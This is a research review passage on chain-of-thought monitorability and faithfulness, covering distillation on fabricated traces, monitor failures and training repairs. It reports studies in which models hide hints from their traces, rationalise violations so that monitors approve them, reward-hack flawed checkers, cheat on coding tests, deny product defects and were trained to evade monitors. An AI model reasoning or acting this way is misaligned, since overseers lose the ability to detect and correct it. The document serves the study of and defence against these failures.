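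False alarms are also hard to define. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out that a cue can influence an answer other than D, so a flag on such an answer may be correct. They leave false alarms out of their score, but acknowledge that a model could then score perfectly by citing every detail in the prompt as influential.

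### What the trace has to share with the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out when reading a trace can help a monitor at all. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property of interest, such as whether a program hard-codes the results its tests expect. The model writes $Z$ from $X$, then $O$ from both, and $Y$ depends only on the output and the prompt. The information that the trace and the output share then splits into two parts:

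$$I(Z;O\mid X)=I(Z;Y\mid X)+I(Z;O\mid X,Y)$$

The first part concerns the property, and the second concerns everything else about the output. If the left side is zero, the trace doesn't help predict the output, so a monitor gains nothing from reading it. Shared information is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because all of it may be in the second part. A trace might make a program's loops and variable names easy to predict without showing whether the program will cheat.

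Even information about the property may not improve the monitor's verdicts. Anwar and colleagues show that the best possible monitor gains an accuracy $\delta$ from the trace, where

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;Y\mid X)}$$

The gain in accuracy can be zero even when its upper limit is above zero. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks, and a certain phrase appears in 20% of its traces. The model cheats in 30% of the runs with the phrase and 5% of the runs without it. The best guess is "no cheating" with or without the phrase, so accuracy stays at 90%. The phrase would help only a monitor that ranks traces for someone to review.

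Real monitors fall short of the best possible one. Anwar and colleagues show that the shortfall in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, with

$$\epsilon\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(O\mid X,Z)\,\|\,q(O\mid X,Z)\big)}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(g(Y\mid X,O)\,\|\,v(Y\mid X,O)\big)}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

$\pi$ gives the model's real output probabilities after a trace, and $q$ gives the monitor's estimate of them. $g$ labels outputs correctly, and $v$ is the monitor's version of $g$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A monitor with a large information gap misjudges what the model will do after writing a given trace. A monitor with a large elicitation error would mislabel the output even if it could see it. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger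 problem with current models.

Anwar and colleagues didn't study distillation, so applying their account to fabricated traces is an inference. A fabricated trace easily meets their necessary condition, because its writer worked from the answer and the trace therefore shares a lot of information with it. They note that a post-hoc explanation can satisfy the condition. But a monitor reads the student's own traces, not the training text. If the student learned to write steps that have little to do with its output, the shared information would shrink. If it learned to write "let me check" and then never change its answer, a monitor used to real checks would predict corrections that don't come, which widens the information gap. If it learned to argue smoothly for bad outputs, elicitation error could rise.

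The account also covers only properties of the output. It doesn't cover whether a hint influenced an answer, since an answer of D looks the same whether it came from the hint or from a calculation. The earlier limit on what a trace writer can recover is more relevant to such influences.

### When faithfulness and monitorability come apart

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured faithfulness and monitorability in the same models. They used reinforcement learning to shorten the reasoning of two Qwen3 models and Olmo3-7B in three ways: a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They measured faithfulness by how much a model's trace helped other models predict its answer to a related question. If the predictors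 are right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, their accuracy has risen by 12 of a possible 40 points, so the score is 30%.

The faithfulness score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting, mainly because the models answered less consistently rather than because their traces lost content. On one task, the original Olmo model predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels. After training with a medium length target, it still answered "yes" for most patients with diabetic levels, but also for about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its traces still named glucose as the main factor, but glucose now predicted its answers poorly, and its faithfulness score on the task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

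Monitoring held up better. In one test, the prompt revealed a user's political views or other preferences, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had adjusted its advice to suit them. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter, because a monitor needs only one sentence in the trace about the user's leanings to detect the adjustment.

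The other test added a misleading remark to medical questions, such as that most colleagues favoured option A. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but under the tightest length target all three models fell by more than 0.2, with the smaller Qwen model dropping from 0.87 to 0.62. In the larger Qwen model, the remark often disappeared from the trace. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that 40% had ignored the remark, up from 6%. The smaller model kept the remark but increasingly presented it as agreeing with its own clinical argument (37% of responses, up from 11%). A trace writer who starts from the teacher's answer could easily treat a cue the same way. But these models changed under pressure to meet length targets, and none had been trained on reconstructed reasoning.

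Conversely, monitoring can fail even when the trace may be faithful. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B a tendency, such as complying with harmful requests or choosing immediate payoffs over larger delayed ones. They then put principles in its prompt that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and more often argued that it was following them. In one trace, it justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the anger would lead to social change.

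The untrained Llama model, acting as monitor, caught some violations when it saw only the answer but approved the same answers when it also saw the reasoning. The number of these cases grew during training. Howe and Carroll note that such a trace could be a perfectly accurate record of biased reasoning and still mislead. The reasoning misled a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most 2 of 60 cases. This result should reassure only developers who can afford strong monitors, and Howe and Carroll say providers commonly use small ones to save time and money.

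*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents two cases from November 2026. In one, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with the step of identifying a flaw. Suppressing that direction changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, so the written step probably reflects something the model uses. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, but their grades were right only 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the most common grade.

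The jury unanimously accepted an analysis claiming that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow it. This cannot happen because the function that measures the string and the ones that copy it all stop at the same null character. Two human graders agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but feasible. The jury's mistake looks like what Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error.

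In the other case, a monitor correctly separated answers that an authority's hint had changed from answers that the hint hadn't changed, while seven kinds of analysis failed to find a compact mechanism inside the model. Neither case is a clean demonstration, because the difference from random directions in the first was borderline ($p=0.051$), and in the second a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor. Still, Li and colleagues' main demand, that claims about faithfulness and claims about monitorability each have their own evidence, is reasonable.

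### How a fabricated warm start could weaken monitoring

Nobody appears to have compared monitors' scores on students trained on fabricated traces with their scores on students trained on raw traces. There are three reasons to expect a difference, and related experiments support some more strongly than others.

A fabricated trace can omit influences on the teacher's answer, because its writer can recover only those that the visible output reveals. If a student learned from such traces to follow hints while giving only reasons based on the question itself, even a perfect monitor would have little evidence that a hint had influenced the answer. It could see the hint in the prompt and suspect that the student used it, but acting on that suspicion would raise false alarms in runs where the student had ignored the hint. The limit on what the writer can recover is a mathematical result, but the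 effect on the student is untested.

A student might also pick up a style of tidy justification. Howe and Carroll's experiment is direct evidence that plausible justifications can mislead a small monitor, but their model learned to write them through reinforcement learning. Mahdavi and colleagues' student learned to write hints to itself, which is good evidence that a student can copy a style from written traces. No experiment has yet shown that a justifying style copied from fabricated traces misleads a monitor.

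A related worry is that fine-tuning could give a model more control over what appears in its reasoning. In an April 2026 research note, Nishimura-Gasparian trained four open models on 240 examples each. Each example paired an instruction about the form of the reasoning, such as a word limit, with a trace from the model that the researchers had edited to comply. On a separate set of instructions, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. This result is more relevant here than most because the edited traces were partly fabricated.

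But a warm start normally contains no instructions about reasoning, so it may not teach this kind of control. Nishimura-Gasparian also didn't show that monitorability fell. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on the control task and the monitoring evaluation. Better compliance is therefore a reason to measure monitorability again, but it doesn't show whether monitorability has changed.

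Finally, the student may settle on an answer before it reasons. Lee and colleagues found a modest tendency to do this in students trained on answer-conditioned traces, and Boppana and colleagues found models that kept reasoning after settling on an answer. This would matter most if the monitor has to explain why the student chose an answer, because the trace would not contain the decision. It might do little harm if the monitor only has to predict the output, which could even be easier when the trace states the answer early.

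### Hard tasks can force reasoning into the text

One argument against these worries is that a model can hide only the reasoning it can do without writing it down. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished traces that rationalize an answer the model already has from traces the model needs to find an answer. They argued that monitoring failures occur with the first kind, and that reasoning becomes monitorable when the task requires the model to write it out. Dangerous behaviour such as planned sabotage is probably hard enough to require written reasoning.

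*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, published by the AI evaluator METR in August 2025, tested what a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning on maths problems that were too hard for the models. Each prompt included a clue that either stated the answer or required a calculation to find it. Of 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly left out both the clue and the steps for decoding it. A detector that saw the trace but not the clue caught 99.3% of the runs that used the clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught 99% of the runs that used the easiest clues, even though the traces often didn't acknowledge them.

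A right answer to a very hard problem is suspicious if the trace contains no real solution, which helped the detector. It might lose this advantage with a student trained on fabricated traces, because a student practiced at leading up to known answers might write something closer to a real solution. The student would still have to make the steps work on a problem it can't solve. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually ignored them without it.

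In 2026, Dhoot repeated Emmons and colleagues' experiment on 11 models from six families. When a hint simply stated a wrong answer, every model silently followed it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than it would have chosen that answer without the hint. When the hint needed a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points. The models may have been unable to decode the hard hints or just less willing to follow them, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Dhoot also found that most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models do more without writing, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

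Bürger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the argument. They had Qwen3-8B choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 details about each patient. They kept only cases that the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without reasoning, so the trace was necessary. Then they removed one detail at a time and compared large samples of traces. The patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a record entry about the hormone thyroxine at least 24%, yet the model almost never gave either as a reason in its traces.

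The researchers also checked whether these details affected the answer without going through the reasoning. They took traces written without a detail, inserted the detail only after the model had reached an answer, and measured how much the answer changed. The change was about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning, although the traces did not give the details as reasons.

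These findings are compatible with METR's if the key factor is what the model needs to write about. METR's hard clues required reasoning steps about the clue itself. A diagnosis requires a long trace, but the patient's sex can influence that trace without any steps about it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work once a behaviour requires enough consecutive steps of its own. They tested only harmless details and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so it remains unknown whether dangerous behaviour requires that many steps.

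The distinction matters for warm starts because it limits what good training text can achieve. Even if fabricated traces with sound steps make a student's answers depend on its reasoning, as o3-mini's explanations did, the student could still fail to mention what biased those steps.

### Whether silent nudges matter

On a more relaxed view, traces do omit influences, but this does little harm to monitoring. *Thought Branches* suggested that an unmentioned hint may slightly bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check a step. The model leaves the hint out because mentioning it wouldn't help solve the problem, which doesn't require any intent to hide it. The bias can act only through what the model computes between one written token and the next. It could make a model favour a bad option, but a plan with many dependent steps would have to appear in the text.

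Bürger and colleagues' diagnoses fit this picture of nudging well. The claim that elaborate plans need written reasoning has less direct support, since METR's clues are only a proxy for such plans. The argument is also no reason for reassurance when the bias itself is the harm, as with a model that screens job applicants or advises on medical treatment. It is weaker, too, for habits a student learned in training, because a monitor can at least see a hint in the prompt, while a learned preference may leave no sign in either the prompt or the trace.

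### What reinforcement learning does to a warm-start habit

Training continues after a warm start, and developers who want to keep reasoning monitorable may then base rewards and penalties only on the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) finds that this can still make traces look safer than the model's behaviour, through two mechanisms.

Rewarding safe-looking outputs may also make a student's traces look safe, for two reasons. First, the same weights write the trace and the output, so learning to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize to the traces. Second, the output depends on the trace before it, so a safe-looking trace may make a safe-looking output more likely. When that output earns a reward, training reinforces the whole attempt, including the trace. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, for example, the advantage $A_i$ applies to the whole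 attempt. If a warm start on fabricated traces had already made safe-looking traces common, training would presumably have more of them to reinforce.

Anwar and colleagues found that monitoring got worse even when the reward depended only on the task. In one of their environments, a flawed checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a hard maths problem. In another, it accepted formal versions of theorems that were valid code but meant nothing. The models learned to exploit both flaws, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply because the traces read like honest work and often contained correct steps. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge rated the traces almost 4 for being easy to follow, but only 2.1 (maths) and 1.0 (theorems) for how completely they showed the steps leading to the output.

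Reinforcement learning can also improve monitorability, at least for a while. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked Qwen3-4B and a small model distilled from R1, both trained on long traces before reinforcement learning. The table shows how much the monitor's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with different training data. The late gain is measured from the early peak.

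| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Xiong and colleagues used the best score from the first 300 steps, which favours lucky measurements. The gains also don't seem to come from greater reliance on the reasoning. As scores rose, the model tended to attend less to the trace and more to the prompt when answering. The tests put their hints in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt could score higher without relying more on its reasoning.

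Scores were lower on harder test questions, which fits poorly with the idea that difficulty makes a model write out its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues suggest that on problems beyond its ability, a model may use a hint without clearly writing out the steps. They also found that output was usually less varied when scores were higher. Reinforcement learning seems to narrow a model's reasoning to fewer patterns. If a warm start has already made one pattern dominant, this narrowing might entrench it, though they did not compare different warm starts.

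The advantage formula gives a rough idea of which habits would survive training. Suppose a student attempts a question 16 times. In 12 attempts it guesses and then justifies the guess, and in the other 4 it derives the answer. If half of each kind are correct, both have an average advantage of zero, so training reinforces neither over the other. If all 4 derivations but only 4 of the 12 guesses are correct, the derivations average $+1$ and the guesses $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the guessing habit should weaken. If all 16 attempts begin with a guess, there is no derivation to reinforce.

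The formula implies that later training should tend to remove habits that lead to wrong answers, such as guessing early on hard problems, as long as the student avoids them in some attempts. It gives no similar reason to expect training to remove a habit of leaving out influences, because mentioning a hint adds no reward. Training may even strengthen that habit if the hints in the training questions usually point to the right answer. This is an inference, and real training has side effects that the formula doesn't include, such as the two mechanisms from the ICLR paper.

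The benefit of a warm start on o3-mini's explanations persisted after reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that a warm start can have lasting effects. But the habit learned from those explanations went with higher accuracy, so the reward would tend to reinforce it. The experiment did not include a monitor or test a habit that made oversight harder without hurting accuracy.

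## How to build, check and repair warm-start data

### Training on actions and leaving the reasoning empty

When the teacher's reasoning is hidden, a developer can avoid fabricated traces by training the student only on the teacher's actions. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tried this with agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. The students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, could already reason. Each training step contained an empty reasoning block followed by the teacher's next action, such as a few lines of code, and the loss covered only the action. At test time, the student filled the block with its own reasoning before acting.

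The loss has a second term that limits how far the student drifts from the original model:

$$\text{loss}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i\in A}\big[-\log p(y_i\mid h_i)\big]}_{\text{copy the teacher's actions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{j\in B}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid h_j)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h_j)\big)\big]}_{\text{stay close to the original model}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $p$ gives the student's probabilities, $A$ is the set of token positions in the teacher's actions, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $h_i$ is the text before it. $B$ is the set of positions in "replay" texts, which come from 1,000 responses the student wrote, before training, to mathematics, chat and instruction-following prompts. The second term grows as the student's predictions on these texts move away from those of the original model, $p_0$. Training on the teacher's raw traces cut the small student's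 score on AIME 2025 from 74.7% to 68.9% without this term, and to 74.2% with it.

The replay texts have to come from a different kind of task. When they were the student's own earlier attempts at the target task, action-only training achieved nothing, because the penalty preserved the behaviour that training was meant to change.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo for a user. The open teacher is Qwen3.6-27B, and the teacher with hidden reasoning is GPT-5.6 Luna.

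| Training text | 4B student, open teacher | 4B student, Luna | 32B student, open teacher | 32B student, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Actions | 17.9 | 35.1 | 25.4 | 44.4 |
| Actions and summaries | 34.5 | 48.2 | 29.8 | 59.1 |
| Actions and raw traces | 29.2 | – | 27.8 | – |

The summaries briefly describe the teacher's reasoning at each step. The open teacher condensed its own raw traces into at most two sentences, and for Luna, the researchers used OpenAI's summaries. They put each summary after the empty reasoning block, just before the action. The student never wrote such summaries at test time, so they must have helped by changing how it reasoned or acted. The summaries seem to explain actions well but to be poor examples of reasoning, since moving them inside the reasoning block lowered the small student's success from 34.5% to 23.4% with the open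 teacher and from 48.2% to 33.9% with Luna.

In one variant, a model saw the task, the latest result and the teacher's action, but not the teacher's reasoning, and fabricated an explanation for the action. Training on these explanations brought the small student to 29.0%, about the same as training on raw traces, and gave two-thirds of the gain from real summaries. Fabricated explanations can therefore help even when the student doesn't learn to write them as its own reasoning.

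Action-only training suits a student that already reasons. A base model has no reasoning style to preserve, so this method can't replace its first warm start. The developer also has to remove the teacher's visible commentary, because leaving it in reduced the action-only student to 4.6%, below where it started.

### What an empty block does for faithfulness

Students trained on actions, with or without summaries, kept their own vocabulary but wrote much less. The word "Wait" appeared in 98% of the original small model's early reasoning blocks on AppWorld, 90% after training on actions, 77% after adding summaries, and 5% after training on raw traces. The median block shrank from 541 tokens to 219 with actions and 49 with summaries (the teacher's was 66), so a monitor would have less to read.

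Kopiczko and colleagues also switched off reasoning in a 32B student that they had trained with summaries. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell from 21.7% to 5.1%, while the original model's fell only from 5.8% to 4.2%. The student's training data included empty reasoning blocks, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the drop. The student evidently needed to reason before acting, which is crude evidence that its actions depended causally on its reasoning. The researchers did not run a hint test or use a monitor.

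Those tests are useful because action-only training changes what the student does without giving it the teacher's reasons. If something in a user's message swayed the teacher, the student may learn to respond in the same way and then generate its own explanation. Kopiczko and colleagues note that this kind of transfer first appeared in safety research. Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model on narrowly harmful behaviour with its reasoning switched off, and the model misbehaved broadly even with reasoning switched back on. Empty blocks keep false explanations out of the data, but the student can still pick up habits that its reasoning doesn't explain.

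### Editing the student's own drafts

REDIST, the method in *Beyond the Answer*, builds traces from the student's own attempts. The student tries each question four times. If any attempt is correct, a larger model revises a correct attempt against the supplied documents, without seeing the verified answer. If every attempt fails, the larger model gets the answer and repairs a failed attempt. An untrained copy of the student then reads each candidate trace and tries to answer the question. REDIST keeps the trace that makes the right answer most probable, as long as the copy gives that answer. If no repaired trace leads the copy to the right answer, the student trains on the answer alone.

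Much of each edited trace is the student's own writing. With Qwen3-14B as the editor, revisions changed about 1% of the tokens in correct drafts, and repairs changed about 30% in failed ones. Training on the edited traces raised a Qwen3-8B student's score from 34.2% to 58.4% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, and from 51.6% to 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set it hadn't trained on. Training on answers alone did nearly as well on MuSiQue (56.2%) but lowered the 2WikiMultiHopQA score to 47.9%. Training on traces the editor wrote without seeing the drafts gave 55.4% and 48.3%, so starting from the drafts helped more on the questions the student hadn't trained on.

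REDIST limits which traces are answer-conditioned, but they still make up about 60% of its training examples. Of the 3,691 questions it kept from MuSiQue, 1,004 had repaired traces, and each repair appears four times in the training mixture.

Without the repairs, the scores were 57.7% and 62.6%. That comparison favours the repairs, because the student trained without them saw failed drafts with the correct answer attached. A better comparison would leave those questions out. The selection rule may favour traces that reveal the answer, since these make the answer most probable. A filter removes direct declarations of the answer, but the paper doesn't report an answer-first rate. It also doesn't test mathematics, where Lee and colleagues found most of the harm from answer-conditioned traces. A developer copying a hidden teacher would need another way to verify the answers.

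### Checking a dataset

A developer can check any set of traces by recording where they came from, comparing answer-first rates and running a hint test. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The record should show which model wrote each trace, what instructions it had, and whether it saw the answer, a summary or an earlier draft. It should also note any cue in the question, such as a user's opinion, that might have influenced the teacher. *Beyond the Answer* does part of this by counting its training examples by origin. Suppose a set of 10,000 traces contains 6,000 that a third model wrote from the teacher's answers, 3,000 that the student wrote unaided and 1,000 of unknown origin. The developer removes the 1,000 and tests the 6,000.

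To compare answer-first rates, the developer has the same writer attempt some of these questions without seeing the answers until it has solved 200. Each of those 200 questions then has one trace written with the answer and one written without it.

| | Answer-blind trace answers early | Answer-blind trace answers late |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-conditioned trace answers early | 38 | 52 |
| Answer-conditioned trace answers late | 12 | 98 |

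The answer-first rates are $90/200=45\%$ and $50/200=25\%$, a difference of 20 points. Because the traces come in pairs, the standard error depends on the 64 questions where the two disagree:

$$\frac{\sqrt{52+12-(52-12)^2/200}}{200}\approx 0.037$$

The 95% interval for the difference is therefore about 13 to 27 points. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, rises of 18 to 21 points were accompanied by losses of 16 to 18 points on MATH-500. That is a good reason to rewrite the traces under a neutral instruction, or to delete the line that first states the answer, and then measure again.

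A small difference would not show that the dataset is sound, because a writer told to hide the answer until the end could easily pass, and the sample leaves out questions the writer can't solve unaided. The measure is also of little use when the answer is "yes" or a single digit, which may appear early by chance.

The hint test compares the student before training with one copy trained on the fabricated traces and another trained on answer-blind traces for the same questions. Each of the three versions answers the same questions 1,000 times without a hint and 1,000 times with one. The last column uses Fu and colleagues' bounds for answers that the hint caused.

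| Student | Hinted option, no hint | Hinted option, with hint | Of these, mention the hint | Possible disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 400 | 280 | 60–93% |
| Answer-blind traces | 100 | 400 | 260 | 53–87% |
| Fabricated traces | 100 | 500 | 200 | 25–50% |

For the student in the last row, the hint caused at least 400 of the 500 answers, so $R=0.8$. The share of answers that mention the hint is $D=0.4$, so the bounds are $(0.4+0.8-1)/0.8=0.25$ and $0.4/0.8=0.5$. This range lies entirely below the other two, which is evidence that the fabricated traces reduced disclosure. If 300 of the 500 answers had mentioned the hint, the range would have been 0.5 to 0.75, which overlaps both of the others, and the developer couldn't have told whether the traces reduced disclosure.

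The number of silent answers also matters. It rose from 120 before training to 300 after, partly because the student followed the hint more often. The developer should use the same judge throughout, since the judging method can greatly change the measured disclosure rate. The developer should also test with hints unlike any in the training data.

### Teaching a model to report its influences

If a student fails the hint test, the safest response is to go back to the original model and train on better data. Retraining may be too expensive if the problem appears late, so several groups have tried to repair trained models instead.

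Fu and colleagues tried three training methods. The first fine-tunes models on their own traces, written with extra instructions to explain the part a cue played. In the second, the student writes its own traces, and a frozen copy of the original model with similar extra instructions scores each token. Training then moves the student's predictions partway towards the copy's. The third is reinforcement learning with two judges. One checks whether the answer shows the behaviour that the cue encourages, and the other reads only the trace and checks whether it gives the cue as a reason for that behaviour.

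| | Trace gives the cue as the reason | Trace doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the behaviour | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't | −2 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues tested the three methods on three models with three monitors. The optimistic monitorability score rose in all 27 combinations, and the pessimistic score rose in 26. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning on a Mistral model, whose optimistic score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 and whose pessimistic score rose from 36.6 to 61.6. The monitors differed from the judge used in training, so the models had not just learned to score well with that judge.

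Worryingly, though, the reward can favour dishonest answers over honest ones. Some training prompts give the model an incentive to lie or to answer wrongly on purpose. A dishonest answer earns 4 points if the model admits the dishonesty in its trace, while an honest answer with no sign of giving in to the incentive earns nothing. The monitorability score doesn't penalize misbehaviour that the model admits, so a developer who uses this method should also measure how often the model misbehaves.

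### Making the trace predict the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid judges and labels altogether. Building on their earlier analysis of monitorability, they train a model so that its traces carry more information about its outputs. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of a trace and an output. The reward for pair $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{q_i}{\bar{q}_i}$$

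where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives the output after its own trace, $\bar{q}_i$ is the average of that output's probabilities after each of the traces for the prompt, and $\ell_i$ is the output's length. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.6 after its own trace and 0.2 on average across all the traces. The logarithm is then $\log 3\approx1.1$. If the output is equally probable after every trace, the logarithm is zero and the trace earns nothing. The researchers cap the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the rest.

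A model could raise this reward by developing a private code in which innocent-looking phrases signal particular outputs. To discourage this, the researchers penalize changes to the outputs that follow a given trace. They tested the method on models that other training had made harder to monitor.

| Damaged model | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to evade a monitor | Cheats on coding tasks | 86.3% | 26.6% |
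| | Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| | False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on documents about concealment | Denies known product defects | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the coding model's cheating, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. With the penalty, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

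The third test used another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces the researchers had shortened. They report that the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond, 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, while keeping most of the savings in length. This falls short of the abstract's claim to recover "most or all" of what each model lost. The 56% figure is also hard to reconcile with a later table. The model scored 3.480 out of 4 before repair, so a 56% recovery would bring it to about 3.66, but the table gives 3.465 for the repaired model. The two sets of scores may come from separate gradings.

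The method also made unsafe answers easier to predict in a model that nobody had deliberately damaged, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe answers) rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. But that student learned from R1's raw traces, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a student trained on fabricated traces.

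### Forcing the answer through the trace

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model to make its answers depend causally on its reasoning trace. The training data combines ordinary traces with three altered sets. The first pairs the original question with a trace that argues for a wrong answer, and the model must give that answer. The second adds a misleading cue to the question but keeps the original trace and answer. The third removes the question, leaving only the trace and any multiple-choice options.

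Some of these traces are deliberately fabricated, but on the altered sets the loss covers only the answers, so the model learns to follow a trace it reads without learning to write traces like it. SCOTT's counterfactual training followed the same principle.

CASE also applies a mask at inference that stops the model from attending directly to the question as it writes its answer, so information from the question has to pass through the trace. The evaluation covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four datasets of multiple-choice or true-false questions. It combined four tests of causal dependence into one score from 0 to 1, and CASE scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its score was on average 37% higher than the best rival's, with similar accuracy.

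Most of that gain comes from the mask, as the scores for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of school science questions show.

| Version | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Training only | 0.217 | 0.320 |
| Mask only | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| Both | 0.646 | 0.650 |

The mask makes some of these tests much easier to pass. One test replaces the trace with dots and checks whether the answer changes. A model that can see neither the question nor the reasoning can only guess from the options, so its answer will often change.

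The mask makes the answer depend on the trace, but through the model's activations at the trace's tokens, not only through the words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these activations can carry information from the question that the text doesn't mention. Using the mask also requires control over the software that runs the model. The experiments don't cover tasks such as editing code, where the answer has to reproduce parts of the prompt exactly, and the mask might work badly for them.

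### Truer reasoning, or reasoning that reads better?

All three repairs could improve their scores without making the reasoning truer. Fu and colleagues' reward is the same whether the cue caused the answer or the model would have given it anyway. In the invented example, the untrained student chose the hinted option 100 times in 1,000 without any hint. With the hint present, it could give some of those same answers for its usual reasons, credit the hint, and still earn the full reward. Training could therefore produce false admissions of using the hint as well as true ones.

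The instructions in the two distillation methods partly guard against this by also having the model say when it rejected a cue or reached the same answer independently. Fu and colleagues do not claim that higher scores establish better faithfulness.

The objection to the information reward is that a trace can predict an output without explaining it. A trace that opens with "The answer is D" and then justifies D lets a monitor predict the output, so it would earn a high reward. Answer-conditioned traces encourage this habit. Anwar and colleagues reply that their goal is weaker than faithfulness. They want a trace that shows what the model will do, even if its account of why is incomplete.

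They also have some evidence that training changed more than the wording. In the distilled Qwen model, a simple probe of the activations predicted unsafe answers better after training, with balanced accuracy on HarmBench rising from 71.4% to 80.2%. In the coding experiment, the damaged model solved 47.6% of the tasks when it wrote code from the repaired model's traces, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. Training had mostly changed the model's reasoning, which in turn changed its behaviour. Anwar and colleagues call this "replacement", as opposed to "revelation", in which the model behaves as before but its trace now shows what it is doing. Replacement is welcome if the new behaviour is better, but it doesn't show that the model's traces have become more accurate about the old behaviour.

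Their most direct test of whether the reasoning matters showed only a small gain after repair. It measured the share of traces with at least one passage that changed the probability of the model's final answer by at least 10 percentage points. For the shortened model's GPQA traces, that share rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the confidence intervals overlap, and longer traces have more chances to contain such a passage.

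CASE has stronger evidence of causal dependence but no evidence of disclosure. The mask wouldn't stop a hint from shaping a trace that never mentions the hint.

A developer could test more directly whether a trace is true by removing the stated reason and rerunning the model many times. If the stated reason is a professor's opinion, but the student chooses the same option just as often without it, the explanation was probably false. The reverse test is to remove a cue that doesn't appear in the trace and see whether the answer changes. Both tests work only for influences that the developer can identify and remove, so they can't reveal a preference that the student learned in training.
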